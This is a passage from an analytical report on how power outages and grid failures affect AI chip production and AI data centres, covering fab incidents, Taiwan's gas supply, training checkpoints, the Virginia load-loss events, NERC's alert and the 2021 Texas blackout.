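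The Samsung figures are less certain because Ramseyer (2018), in *Samsung Power Outage Kills 3.5% Of Global Flash For March*, relied on Taiwanese and Korean press reports. The figure of 60,000 wafers is an upper limit, equal to 11 per cent of Samsung's flash output for the month. The half-hour outage apparently did less damage to world supply than Toshiba's 0.07-second dip, so the length of an interruption is a poor guide to the damage it does. It probably matters more what the backup covers and how many production lines share the faulty supply.

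The 2019 case has the best evidence because one of the companies reported its loss to investors. Western Digital (2019) said that the outage had affected both the building's systems and the processing tools, and expected to have about 6 exabytes less flash available (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Shilov (2019), in *Western Digital*, reported that nearly all the equipment was back to normal by the end of July, about six and a half weeks after the outage, and that the outage cost Western Digital alone at least $315 million.

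Shilov's *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage* (2019) puts Western Digital's loss of 6 exabytes at about half the company's quarterly supply. Western Digital had 14 per cent of the market by revenue, which implies that the world was making roughly 86 exabytes a quarter, or 340 a year. The company therefore lost 1.7 per cent of a year's world output. If Toshiba lost 9 exabytes, which is an outside estimate, the two together lost 4.4 per cent. The estimate of annual world output is plausible, since Chen's *No, NAND Will Not Displace Nearline HDDs in 2026* reports that hard disks outsold flash by a factor of 2.3 in capacity the following year, which implies about 440 exabytes of flash in 2020.

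Customers hardly went short, because the industry had made too much flash and was selling from stock. World flash shipments grew by nearly 15 per cent in the quarter after the outage, according to TrendForce's *3Q19 NAND Flash Revenue Grows 10%* (2019). Western Digital shipped 9 per cent more and Toshiba's memory business, by then renamed Kioxia, shipped 20 per cent more, according to Shilov's *NAND Flash Revenue Peaks in Q3 Amid Production Cuts & Outages* (2019). But the outage stopped prices of finished storage products from falling, and the price of flash wafers rose 20 per cent, according to Guru3D's *1q20 nand flash price is projected to continue rising*.

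### How many outages would slow the supply of AI chips

AI chip production has little slack of this kind. Each chip needs a processor, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM, a fast kind of DRAM) and a factory that can package them together. A shortage of any of these delays the finished product. Production is also concentrated. Expansión's *El precio eléctrico de la IA* (2026) cites estimates by the bank UBS that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips designed by Nvidia and others, had about 70 per cent of the market for made-to-order chips in 2025, and that SK Hynix of South Korea took about 56 per cent of HBM revenue.

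The share of a year's world supply lost in an outage is roughly

share of world supply made at the site × weeks of output lost ÷ 52.

If a site that made half the world's leading AI processors had an accident as bad as the one at Yokkaichi in 2019, it would lose half a quarter's output, or 6.5 weeks. The world would lose about 6 per cent of a year's supply (0.5 × 6.5 ÷ 52), or three weeks of production. It would take two such accidents in a year to cut supply by more than 10 per cent. Samsung is said to have lost much less in its 2018 accident, 11 per cent of one month's output. Even a company that made every AI chip in the world would need 11 accidents of that size in a year to lose 10 per cent of its annual output. At the rate large AI data centres have been growing, a 10 per cent loss in one year would delay that growth by weeks or a few months.

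The same accident would hurt customers more in 2026 than in 2019, because memory is scarce and there is no surplus to sell. However, the best-reported disruptions of 2026 had causes other than power cuts. Two fires in less than two weeks disrupted SK Hynix's memory site at Cheongju (Tsai, *Second fire in less than two weeks*, 2026). An explosion shut an Intel server-processor factory in Israel for about two weeks, and Intel expects to lose about $600 million in revenue (Tom's Hardware, *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*, 2026). At Samsung, a one-day labour action in April reportedly cut memory output by 18 per cent during the affected shift. TrendForce estimated that an 18-day strike, which Samsung later averted, could have affected 3 to 4 per cent of the world's DRAM supply (MegaObzor, *Samsung готовится приостановить производство памяти*).

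The incident reports are good evidence that factories are sensitive to power failures, but not of how often outages will happen, because news reports leave out the dips that batteries absorb. Yokkaichi had two serious failures in under nine years, and the output lost in them was between 5 and 6 per cent of one year's world flash production, or well under 1 per cent a year on average. Yokkaichi is in this sample because it failed, so its record probably overstates how often factories fail. These accidents also happened on dependable grids, in Japan and South Korea, so we can't infer from them what would happen on a grid that was getting worse. Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, stayed offline for nearly a month after winter storms destabilised the state's grid in 2021, much longer than a local fault usually lasts.

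### Taiwan's electricity supply

A grid failure would harm AI most in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. The island imported 95 per cent of its energy in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan's energy resilience*, a think-tank analysis from early 2026. Natural gas generated nearly 48 per cent of its electricity, up from 17 per cent in 2006, and Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. The gas arrives by ship as a very cold liquid that is hard to store, and the tanks held only 11 days' supply. TSMC alone uses about 9 per cent of Taiwan's electricity (Saleem, 2026, *TSMC Consumes 9% Of Taiwan's Electricity*), and electronics manufacturers as a whole use nearly a quarter.

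In 2026, fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz and stopped production at Qatar's largest gas export plant. Qatar had supplied about a third of Taiwan's gas. The Atlantic Council warned that a long crisis could lead to power rationing in Taiwan in the summer, when demand can be up to 40 per cent higher than in February. The government might then have to choose between supplying power to homes and to chip factories.

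Taiwan's government planned to redirect gas cargoes from countries such as the United States and Australia, then swap deliveries with Japan and South Korea, and finally buy whatever was for sale (Liu and Lee, 2026, *Gas supply secure through March, minister says amid rationing fears*). Taiwan needed 22 cargoes for March and April, about one every three days, and had secured 20 of them by 9 March (Tseng and Ko, 2026, *Taiwan's natural gas supply sufficient through April, minister says*). It also arranged to burn more coal from May (The Straits Times, *Taiwan pivots to coal power as Mid-East war disrupts global LNG market*).

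The plan worked, and by late July Taiwan had come through the crisis without a power cut, according to Arab 48's *كيف تجنّبت صناعة الرقائق في تايوان أخطر أزمة اقتصاديّة في تاريخها؟* (2026), although gas for immediate delivery cost nearly twice as much as before the war. Taiwan could afford it, with $597 billion in foreign reserves, while countries with less money had to ration power and close some factories. The government also proposed an extra budget of $19.8 billion, nearly 70 per cent of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. Taiwan's experience suggests that a fuel shock does not have to stop chip production, and it supports the argument in the previous section that rich buyers are the last to go without.

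Taiwanese officials are more confident in the island's energy supply than its chip industry is. When Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that a disruption to that supply could devastate the world economy, the economy ministry dismissed his concerns, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry also said that reserve capacity, the generating capacity left over after meeting demand, stayed above 6 per cent throughout 2025 and above 10 per cent on 342 days (Chuang (2026), *Taiwan says 2025 power supply stayed ample as demand eased*). But the island's chip industry association, whose chairman is a senior TSMC executive, asked in April for strategic reserves of gas and of helium, which chipmakers also need, according to VnEconomy's *Ngành chip Đài Loan kêu gọi tích trữ helium, LNG*. The association also backed restarting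 nuclear plants, which it had not done before.

Lightning can disrupt a factory's power even when the grid has a comfortable reserve. Tom's Hardware's *Northern Taiwan power outage causes small impact on Micron and Nanya fabs* reports that one August, a lightning strike caused a voltage drop at two of Micron's memory factories in Taiwan, and another memory maker, Nanya, lost power for 20 minutes. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) kept most of Nanya's crucial equipment running, including the lithography and etching areas, and Tom's Hardware expected little effect on memory supply. However, Expansión notes that generators and duplicate systems don't solve a general shortage of electricity.

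In a general shortage, the government could still keep TSMC running. Coal generates about 39 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, four times what TSMC uses, and the chip industry accounts for about a fifth of GDP, which gives the government a strong reason to prioritise it. But TSMC's suppliers and the rest of the grid would need power too. Saleem reports that a new law would force TSMC to generate its own electricity. That could protect it from faults on the public grid, but if the new plants burned gas, they would depend on the same gas shipments.

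By 2027, Taiwan plans to have enough storage for 24 days of gas at the normal rate of use. That would give buyers more time to find replacement cargoes, which were enough in 2026 because ships could still reach the island. If a blockade stopped the ships, the stored gas would run out and Taiwan could not use its foreign reserves to import more.

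## Operating records of data centres during power disturbances

A data centre withstands a power cut much better than a chip factory does, because the data centre has backup power and engineers can restart a training run from its last checkpoint. Power cuts therefore harm AI companies less than the continuity claim implies. But the equipment that protects data centres has begun to cause problems for the grid.

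### What happens when the grid fails

A fault on a power line lowers the voltage at every site nearby. Sensors at a data centre detect the drop, and a switch disconnects the computers from the grid in less than one cycle (about 17 milliseconds on a 60-hertz supply). According to an engineer who designs such systems, writing in POWER Magazine, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) then runs the computers from its batteries, a signal goes out to start the generators, and the site keeps computing without losing a transaction.

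The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the non-profit body that sets reliability standards for North America's grids. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the main designs of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Some data centres have large central units of 2 to 5 megawatts, and others put a unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack of servers. Both designs use batteries. A rotary UPS instead stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps the power on until a clutch connects a diesel engine.

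After that, the site can run for as long as it has fuel. A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 600,000 litres a day, or 17 road tankers. A one-gigawatt site would need 170 tankers a day, one every eight or nine minutes. Diesel works well for a cut of a few hours, but poorly for a shortage that lasts for days while roads are blocked, as happened in the Texas storm of 2021.

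How a site returns to the grid depends on its equipment. After a brief dip, a battery UPS usually reconnects by itself as soon as the voltage is normal. A site with a rotary UPS typically stays on its diesel engines until someone switches it back by hand. If many sites reconnect at once, the sudden extra demand can disturb the grid again, so NERC advises grid operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may return.

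### How often the backup fails

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, surveys their operators every year. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that in 2025, half of the operators had had an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. About one in ten of those outages was serious or severe, so about one operator in 20 had had one. In the institute's next annual survey, fewer operators had had an outage with some impact, although the costs were still rising.

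Power problems caused 45 per cent of operators' most recent impactful outages, down from 54 per cent a year earlier. Only 96 operators answered that question, so the margin of error is about ten points either way and the fall may not be real. If outages happen at random, a 50 per cent chance of at least one outage in three years implies about 0.23 outages a year for each operator. Power problems would cause about 0.1 of these, or one every ten years. Many operators have several sites, so the rate for a single site should be lower.

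A power outage at a data centre is usually caused by a failure of its own equipment. Donnellan and colleagues don't count grid failures as the primary cause, because they expect the grid to fail occasionally and a well-built site should keep running when it does. When they asked about major power-related outages, 39 per cent of respondents named the uninterruptible power supply as a common cause, 34 per cent named the switch that transfers the site between the grid and its generators, and 28 per cent named the generators. An unreliable grid still makes outages more likely, because every grid failure is another chance for this equipment to fail.

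The rush to build may be making failures more likely. Generators, transformers and UPS units are scarce, so some owners have bought second-hand equipment or turned to suppliers that have never equipped a data centre. Donnellan and colleagues believe these purchases have contributed to several failures.

These statistics describe data centres in general, and most very large AI sites are too new to have much of a record. Some companies built training sites quickly, with relatively little backup, to designs like those of cryptocurrency mines. A mine loses little besides income during an outage, so its owner has no reason to buy a full set of generators. Companies wouldn't have built training sites with so little backup if training needed an unbroken supply. More recent training sites tend to have better protection, often at the level Uptime calls Tier III, which lets operators take any one piece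 of equipment out of service without shutting the site down.

### Checkpoints and how often to save them

During training, a model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) change a little at every step. If the computers lose power, whatever is in their working memory disappears. Engineers therefore pause training at intervals to copy the parameters, and the other numbers the training program needs, to permanent storage. After an interruption, they load the latest copy and repeat the steps taken since it was made.

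Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes time on repeated work. Suppose a save takes time s, the interval between saves is T, and interruptions come on average every M. Saving takes up a share s/T of the time. An interruption comes on average halfway through an interval, so it costs T/2 of repeated work, which is a share T/(2M). The total loss is

s/T + T/(2M),

which is smallest when

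T = √(2 × s × M).

At that interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2s/M). The formula, an approximation John Young published in 1974, works well when a save takes much less time than the average gap between failures. It leaves out the time needed to restart.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has the best-known record of interruptions during AI training. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or once every 3.1 hours (186 minutes). If each save had paused training for one minute, the best interval between saves would have been √(2 × 1 × 186) minutes, or about 19 minutes.

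| Average time between interruptions | Time per save | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (Llama 3) | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 3.1 hours (Llama 3) | 6 seconds | 6 minutes | 3% |
| 31 minutes (six times as many GPUs) | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 25% |
| 31 minutes (six times as many GPUs) | 6 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 8% |
| 1 week (one power cut a week, no other faults) | 1 minute | 2.4 hours | 1.4% |
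| 1 year (one power cut a year, no other faults) | 1 minute | 17 hours | 0.2% |

The rows for a larger cluster assume that each GPU fails as often as in Meta's run. If so, a company that trains on 100,000 GPUs has to save its progress much faster or lose a large part of its training time, even if the grid never fails.

Hardware faults are the usual cause of interruptions to large training runs. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of its unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, including 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Power supply units inside the servers caused three. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on effective training. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported a better result in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), with 97 per cent effective time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. That run was smaller, so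 it should have had fewer faults. Donnellan and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that component failures still repeatedly force training sites to stop and restart their runs, and that the problem is getting worse as sites grow.

At Meta's rate, training would be interrupted more than 2,800 times a year. One power cut a week would add 52 interruptions, an increase of less than 2 per cent. Anyone who trains a large model must already be able to recover from interruptions every few hours, so a power cut usually means repeating only a few minutes of work.

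### How much training time power cuts would take

The rest of the cost is the time that the computers spend switched off. Take a site that loses power once a year for 24 hours and has no generators. It loses

24 ÷ 8,760 = 0.27 per cent

of the year. A run that should take 100 days would take about six and a half hours longer on average, although an unlucky run would lose the whole day. On Uptime's figures this is already a pessimistic case for a site on an ordinary grid.

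Now suppose that the grid cuts the site off for eight hours every week, as utilities do in countries with chronic shortages. The site loses

8 ÷ 168 = 4.8 per cent

of its time. Restarting adds to this, because engineers have to bring the cooling back, check the network, replace whatever failed when the power came on, and load the checkpoint. If all that takes another four hours, the loss rises to 7.1 per cent and the 100-day run takes nearly 108 days.

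A loss of 5 to 7 per cent is small compared with how fast AI companies are adding compute. At the recent growth rate of the large AI data centres that the IEA tracks, the industry adds 5 per cent in about two and a half weeks. If every AI data centre in the world lost eight hours a week, compute would be where it would otherwise have been less than a month earlier. (A company with expensive chips would also move somewhere else long before it accepted this every week.)

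Training needs a large total amount of electricity, but the supply doesn't strictly have to be continuous. A five-minute battery gives enough time to save a final checkpoint and shut down properly. Training becomes impractical when interruptions are so frequent that the computers spend most of their time restarting. Very few grids fail that often, but a site that lost power every six hours and took four hours to restart would train for only about two hours in each six, even if every cut lasted only a moment.

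Inference depends much more on continuity than training does, because people want their answers when they ask, whereas a company can finish a training run a week late. A service that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is down for less than nine hours a year, while eight hours of downtime a week adds up to 416 hours a year. Donnellan and colleagues say that inference clearly needs high resiliency, but they leave open how much training needs.

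Inference is protected differently, because a company can send requests to another site. The second site needs spare chips, which are expensive while chips are scarce, and must be on a part of the grid that still works. Spreading work over several sites also makes the software more complicated, and its faults can go unnoticed. A company that serves users from ten well-separated sites with some spare capacity can lose one without most users noticing, unless all ten are on the grid that failed.

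### Data centres that leave the grid all at once

When a data centre switches to its own power, it stops drawing from the grid, which has to adjust to the lost demand. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Within a minute and a half, demand fell by roughly 1,500 megawatts. NERC found that the entire drop came from data centres and that their own equipment, not the utility's, had disconnected them.

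When a line has a fault, circuit breakers at both ends routinely open to isolate it, then close again automatically because many faults clear quickly, for example when a branch falls off the wires. This fault was permanent. The breakers at each end tried to close three times, mostly at different times, so the fault produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, for a total of about a third of a second, and the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

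A battery UPS can carry a data centre through dips like these and return it to the grid straight away. But many of the data centres also had a control scheme that counted dips. If it counted three within a minute, it moved the site to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

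Bauer (2025), in the NERC presentation *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate data-centre loads, at 25 to 30 substations, that had each dropped by between 2 and 85 megawatts. A grid can easily cope with the loss of 85 megawatts, but these losses caused trouble because dozens of sites had similar settings and responded to the same dip at the same moment.

When demand drops suddenly, power plants produce more than the grid is using, so its frequency rises. Voltage also rises because less current flows through the lines. In the Energy Connects article *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*, NERC compares a loss of this size to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning. Planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not of this much demand. The consequences in 2024 were mild. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled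 in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting equipment that supports voltage.

A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in Virginia and other eastern states, put the loss at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800. The largest event yet occurred in the same area on 22 July 2026. A cable pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. The protective equipment again cleared the fault correctly, but about 3,800 megawatts of load still left the grid, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). Dominion, the local utility, lost 22 per cent of its load in about a minute.

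This time the first disconnections caused more. About 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected while the breakers were trying to reconnect the line. That raised the voltage, and a little over a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. (The two figures add up to more than the total because the estimates are preliminary.) The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, about twice as far above normal as in 2024. PJM told power plants to produce less and had the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour. No major reliability problem followed, but a larger disturbance that set off further disconnections in this way could be much more dangerous. Donnellan and colleagues say there have already been near misses that could have led to major grid outages.

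The data centres' owners had little reason to choose other settings. Switching to backup power uses a little diesel, while 57 per cent of the operators in Uptime's survey said their latest major outage had cost over $100,000. The engineer writing in POWER Magazine points out that on 22 July the equipment in each building did exactly what its owner wanted. Emanuel Bernabeu, a PJM manager, said that the sites are too sensitive and disconnect too early. PJM had the same problem with wind and solar farms, whose electronics also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. This is a precedent for fixing the problem at data centres, mostly by changing settings.

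### NERC's alert and the rules that followed

NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level of warning, on 4 May 2026. It was NERC's third Level 3 alert, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). A survey after a lower-level alert in 2025 had shown that many grid companies lacked adequate procedures for data centres. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reported that NERC examined 33,282 megawatts of operating data-centre load, and that grid companies' models couldn't predict how 77 per cent of it would behave in a disturbance.

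The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), covers AI training, ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines. It sets out seven "essential actions" for the companies that plan and run the grid:

1. Collect detailed data on each site, including its UPS settings and how it will reconnect, and model its computers separately from its cooling.
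2. Study how much of this load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable, and which faults could make too much of it leave at once.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or takes on a very different job, such as AI training in place of cryptocurrency mining.
4. Test new sites before they enter normal service, where possible at full load, at no load, and with the voltage 10 per cent too high and too low.
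5. Make sure that ordinary faults don't cause the grid itself to cut off these customers, and work with the customers so that their equipment can stay connected through more disturbances.
6. Install recorders that capture how each site behaves during a fault.
7. Set up direct communication with the sites and give them instructions when an emergency threatens.

According to the text of the alert, these actions aren't mandatory and nobody will face penalties for ignoring them, though Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* described them as mandatory. Grid companies only had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. The alert put no duties on data centre owners, who don't fall under NERC's standards.

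On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power between American states, ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. It also asked for criteria that would bring data centres directly under the rules, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). The 3,800-megawatt event happened six days later. The draft criteria that Wharton presented in August would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage connections, up from the 20 megawatts that NERC was considering in May. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

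However, the first set of standards won't specify how deep or how long a voltage dip data centres must stay connected through, and that rule would have made the most difference in Virginia. PJM expects NERC to add it in 2027. Texas has moved faster. *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the first facilities built to the state's standard were about to open in November 2026. Cooper argues that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing construction. He runs ON.energy, an energy-storage company that stands to gain from such rules, but he is probably right that developers would rather know the requirements before they order equipment. The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, objects to rules that single out one kind of customer. If regulators did nothing, utilities might protect themselves by refusing to connect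 more data centres in crowded areas, which would delay AI companies more than changing settings would.

### Power swings during training

Training also disturbs the grid during normal operation. Thousands of GPUs each process part of the data, then exchange results and wait for one another before the next step. They draw much more power while calculating than while waiting, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta's Llama 3 paper reports instant changes of tens of megawatts when the GPUs waited for a checkpoint or for each other, or when a run started or stopped. Sites have since become much larger, so the swings can be larger.

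Repeated swings in a data centre's demand can be worse than a single large change. Generators and the lines between them have natural frequencies, typically between one cycle every several seconds and a few cycles a second. If demand rises and falls at one of those frequencies, the oscillation can grow with each cycle. It can wear out equipment far from the data centre or cause protective devices to disconnect it. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that these oscillations happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. NERC has rated the extreme fluctuations from AI training a "high impact" risk, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* (2026).

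In *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026), two energy analysts from the firm Carbon Direct describe software and hardware remedies for swings in demand. The simplest software remedy is to keep demand level by having the GPUs perform pointless calculations while they wait. This needs no new equipment but wastes electricity. Engineers can also limit how fast the chips raise and lower their power use.

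Batteries can do the same without the waste, and smoothing the swings takes very little storage. If a 100-megawatt site drops to half power for one second, the batteries need to absorb about 14 kilowatt-hours, a fraction of what an electric car's battery holds. Absorbing and delivering 50 megawatts at once is harder. A training run that crashes takes far more storage to smooth out. To reduce the site's demand on the grid evenly from 100 megawatts to zero over five minutes, the batteries would have to absorb about 4.2 megawatt-hours, 300 times as much. That is still an ordinary size for a grid battery, so the swings look like a cost and a design problem rather than a limit on how large training sites can grow. Roberts's guests argue that the same batteries could also help the grid in other emergencies.

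### Whether AI makes the power supply worse for the neighbours

Most other customers would have noticed nothing during the Virginia events, but AI data centres might still make the everyday supply nearby less reliable. Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) try to measure this effect in *Certificates without Electrons* and call their results the first causal estimates.

They start from a theory about how technology companies buy clean power. A company can buy certificates that match its electricity use over a whole year and still draw on fossil-fuel plants on a windless night. What matters for the grid is the load that the company's own clean supply doesn't cover at each moment, which they write as r. They assume that the harm to reliability is

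φ₁ × (average of r) + φ₂ × (variance of r),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are weights. On this formula, a load that swings does more harm than a steady one of the same average size. A company that generates power on site and stores some of it can bring r close to zero.

To test the theory, they compared 72 American electric utilities month by month between 2022 and 2025. Their measure of power quality is an index from Whisker Labs, a company with sensors in people's homes, that combines surges, sags, brownouts and complete interruptions. A higher score means worse power. They didn't know what was running in each data centre, so they used the release dates of major AI models as a sign of when AI activity was high. Their method, difference-in-differences, asks whether power quality got worse after a release in areas with an AI data centre by more than it did elsewhere:

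index = utility effect + month effect + β × (AI data centre in the area, after a release) + error.

The utility effect removes lasting differences between places, and the month effect removes anything that affected the whole country. β measures the remaining association with AI.

The paper estimates β at 0.38, a large effect on an index with a standard deviation of 0.42. In its interpretation, the average customer near an AI data centre goes from about one outage a year to between 1.5 and two. Brownouts and surges also rise by one or two a year. The share of readings with a badly distorted electrical waveform rises by only 0.06 of a percentage point.

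The paper tested its method by assigning release dates and locations at random, and found no effect. After matching similar areas, it also found no sign that the two groups had already been following different trends. These checks count in the paper's favour, but release dates are a weak measure of AI activity. A company may train a model in one state for months before announcing it, and serve it from ten others for months afterwards. The areas with AI data centres were also growing fast in other ways, and a utility that is digging up streets to connect new customers may cause more outages whatever those customers do. Most household outages come from storms, trees and failed local equipment, and it is hard to see how a new model could nearly double them. The paper also gives two different sizes for its power-quality sample, 2,684 and 1,136 utility-months. The direction of the effect is plausible,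 but its size needs to be confirmed by someone who knows when the computers were running.

The forecast for larger models is supported by even less evidence. It is based on a trend fitted to three models, according to which doubling a model from two trillion to four trillion parameters would make its effect on power quality about 35 per cent worse. Three points can't establish a trend, and a model's electricity use depends on more than its number of parameters.

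Golden and colleagues found that power quality improved after a release where data centres had on-site generation (coefficient −0.12) and worsened where they didn't (+0.23). They take this reversal as the clearest support for their theory. It is physically plausible, since on-site plants can absorb power swings before they reach the neighbours. But only 87 facilities in their inventory had on-site generation, compared with 12,401 that had none. The 87 may also differ in other ways, such as being newer or in places with stronger grids.

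## Investigations of large blackouts and chronic shortage

The disturbances in Virginia were over within minutes. When a whole grid fails, chip factories and data centres over a wide area lose power together, possibly for long enough to use up their backup fuel. Official investigators have reconstructed the near-collapse of the Texas grid in 2021 and the complete blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025 almost second by second. South Africa provides evidence on chronic shortage, because its state utility imposed scheduled power cuts for years.

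### How a grid fails

The large generators on a grid spin in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Power lines can't store energy, so when customers draw more power than the plants produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, which slow down. A falling frequency therefore shows almost immediately that supply is too low.

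Plants with spare capacity raise their output within seconds. If that isn't enough, operators start more plants and call on large customers who have agreed to use less. Their last resort is load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Relays also shed load automatically if frequency drops below a set level.

Running too slowly can damage a turbine, so other relays disconnect power plants when frequency stays low for too long. In what engineers call a cascade, each plant that disconnects makes the shortage worse, which can cause more plants to disconnect until none are left.

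A voltage problem can also start a cascade. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage, while heavily loaded lines absorb it. Operators keep the voltage steady by having power plants supply or absorb reactive power and by switching in shunt reactors, large coils that absorb it. If the voltage still rises too far, protective equipment disconnects generators.

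A grid that has collapsed completely is slow to restart because most power plants need electricity for their own pumps and fans. Operators begin with a few "black-start" plants, often hydroelectric, that can start unaided. They use these to energise a line, start the next plant and reconnect customers in small blocks, since a large block could shut the plants down again. This takes hours, or much longer if equipment is damaged.

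### Texas, February 2021

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), with only weak links to its neighbours. In February 2021 an Arctic front reached the state and power plants began to fail. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official investigation, found that for more than two days ERCOT had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation unavailable, nearly half of the highest winter demand it had ever recorded.

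Across Texas and the neighbouring states, 1,045 generating units failed, failed to start or had to reduce output. Of these units, 58 per cent burned gas and 27 per cent were wind farms. Freezing equipment caused 44 per cent of the failures, and fuel problems, mostly a shortage of gas, caused 31 per cent. Gas wells and processing plants had frozen too. At the lowest point, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half of January's average.

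Load shedding then made the gas shortage worse. Most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers, so some lost power. This reduced the fuel reaching power plants, though FERC and NERC couldn't establish how much gas was lost this way.

ERCOT came close to a total blackout early on 15 February.

| Time | Frequency (hertz) | Total load ERCOT had ordered cut (megawatts) |
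|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 2:02 a.m. | above 60 | 10,500 |

The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes, relays would have disconnected another 17,000 megawatts of power plants, and probably nothing could have saved the grid. Half an hour earlier, the grid had so little reserve left that the loss of one unit producing 133 megawatts lowered the frequency by 0.031 hertz. By comparison, when the much larger eastern grid lost 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in Virginia in 2024, its frequency rose to only 0.047 hertz above normal.

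ERCOT shed load for nearly three days, with a peak of 20,000 megawatts. Utilities were supposed to rotate the cuts, but they had to spare hospitals and other critical customers and keep a further quarter of the load in reserve for automatic shedding. That left too few circuits to rotate between, so many customers stayed without power. *How data centers survived the Texas storm* (2021), a feature in the data-centre magazine DCD, cites a University of Houston study that found the average outage lasted 42 hours. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most from causes connected to the power cuts.

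The 2021 blackouts were largely preventable. After a similar event in 2011, investigators had recommended protecting power plants against cold. In 81 per cent of the freeze-related failures in 2021, the temperature was still above the minimum the plant was supposed to withstand. The gas was still in the ground, so the blackouts are evidence of poor preparation rather than declining energy resources.

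### Why a Texan chip factory lost more than the data centres

The storm hit a chip factory and many data centres on the same grid, which allows a rough comparison. Samsung's factory in Austin lost about 71,000 wafers and took more than a month to return to full output. The large data centres mostly kept running. In DCD's *Evoque, Equinix, DataBank, and more weather Texas storm*, Digital Realty, Equinix, QTS and six other operators said they had switched to generators when needed.

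Every operator that DCD interviewed for its feature had at least 48 hours of diesel on site. Digital Realty's Houston sites lost grid power for 10 to 14 hours at a time and its Dallas sites for 6 to 12, so the fuel was enough. A chip factory would need something closer to its own power station to keep the whole plant running through days of outage. It would also need a lot of very pure water, and more than 14 million people in Texan cities were under orders to boil their water because of burst pipes and low pressure.

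Data-centre operators could also send work to other sites, whereas chipmakers could not move half-made wafers to another factory. Akamai, which delivers web pages and video for other companies, started moving applications and traffic away from a Dallas site that it feared would run out of fuel.

The Texas Advanced Computing Center, a university supercomputer site in Austin, is the closest parallel to an AI training site without backup. It had no diesel generators. Although its power supply had priority, its managers reduced its draw from about 6 megawatts to under 1 megawatt from Monday to Friday to leave more electricity for homes. The reduction lasted four days, or about 1 per cent of a year, whereas a chip factory that stops production for a month loses about 8 per cent of its annual output.

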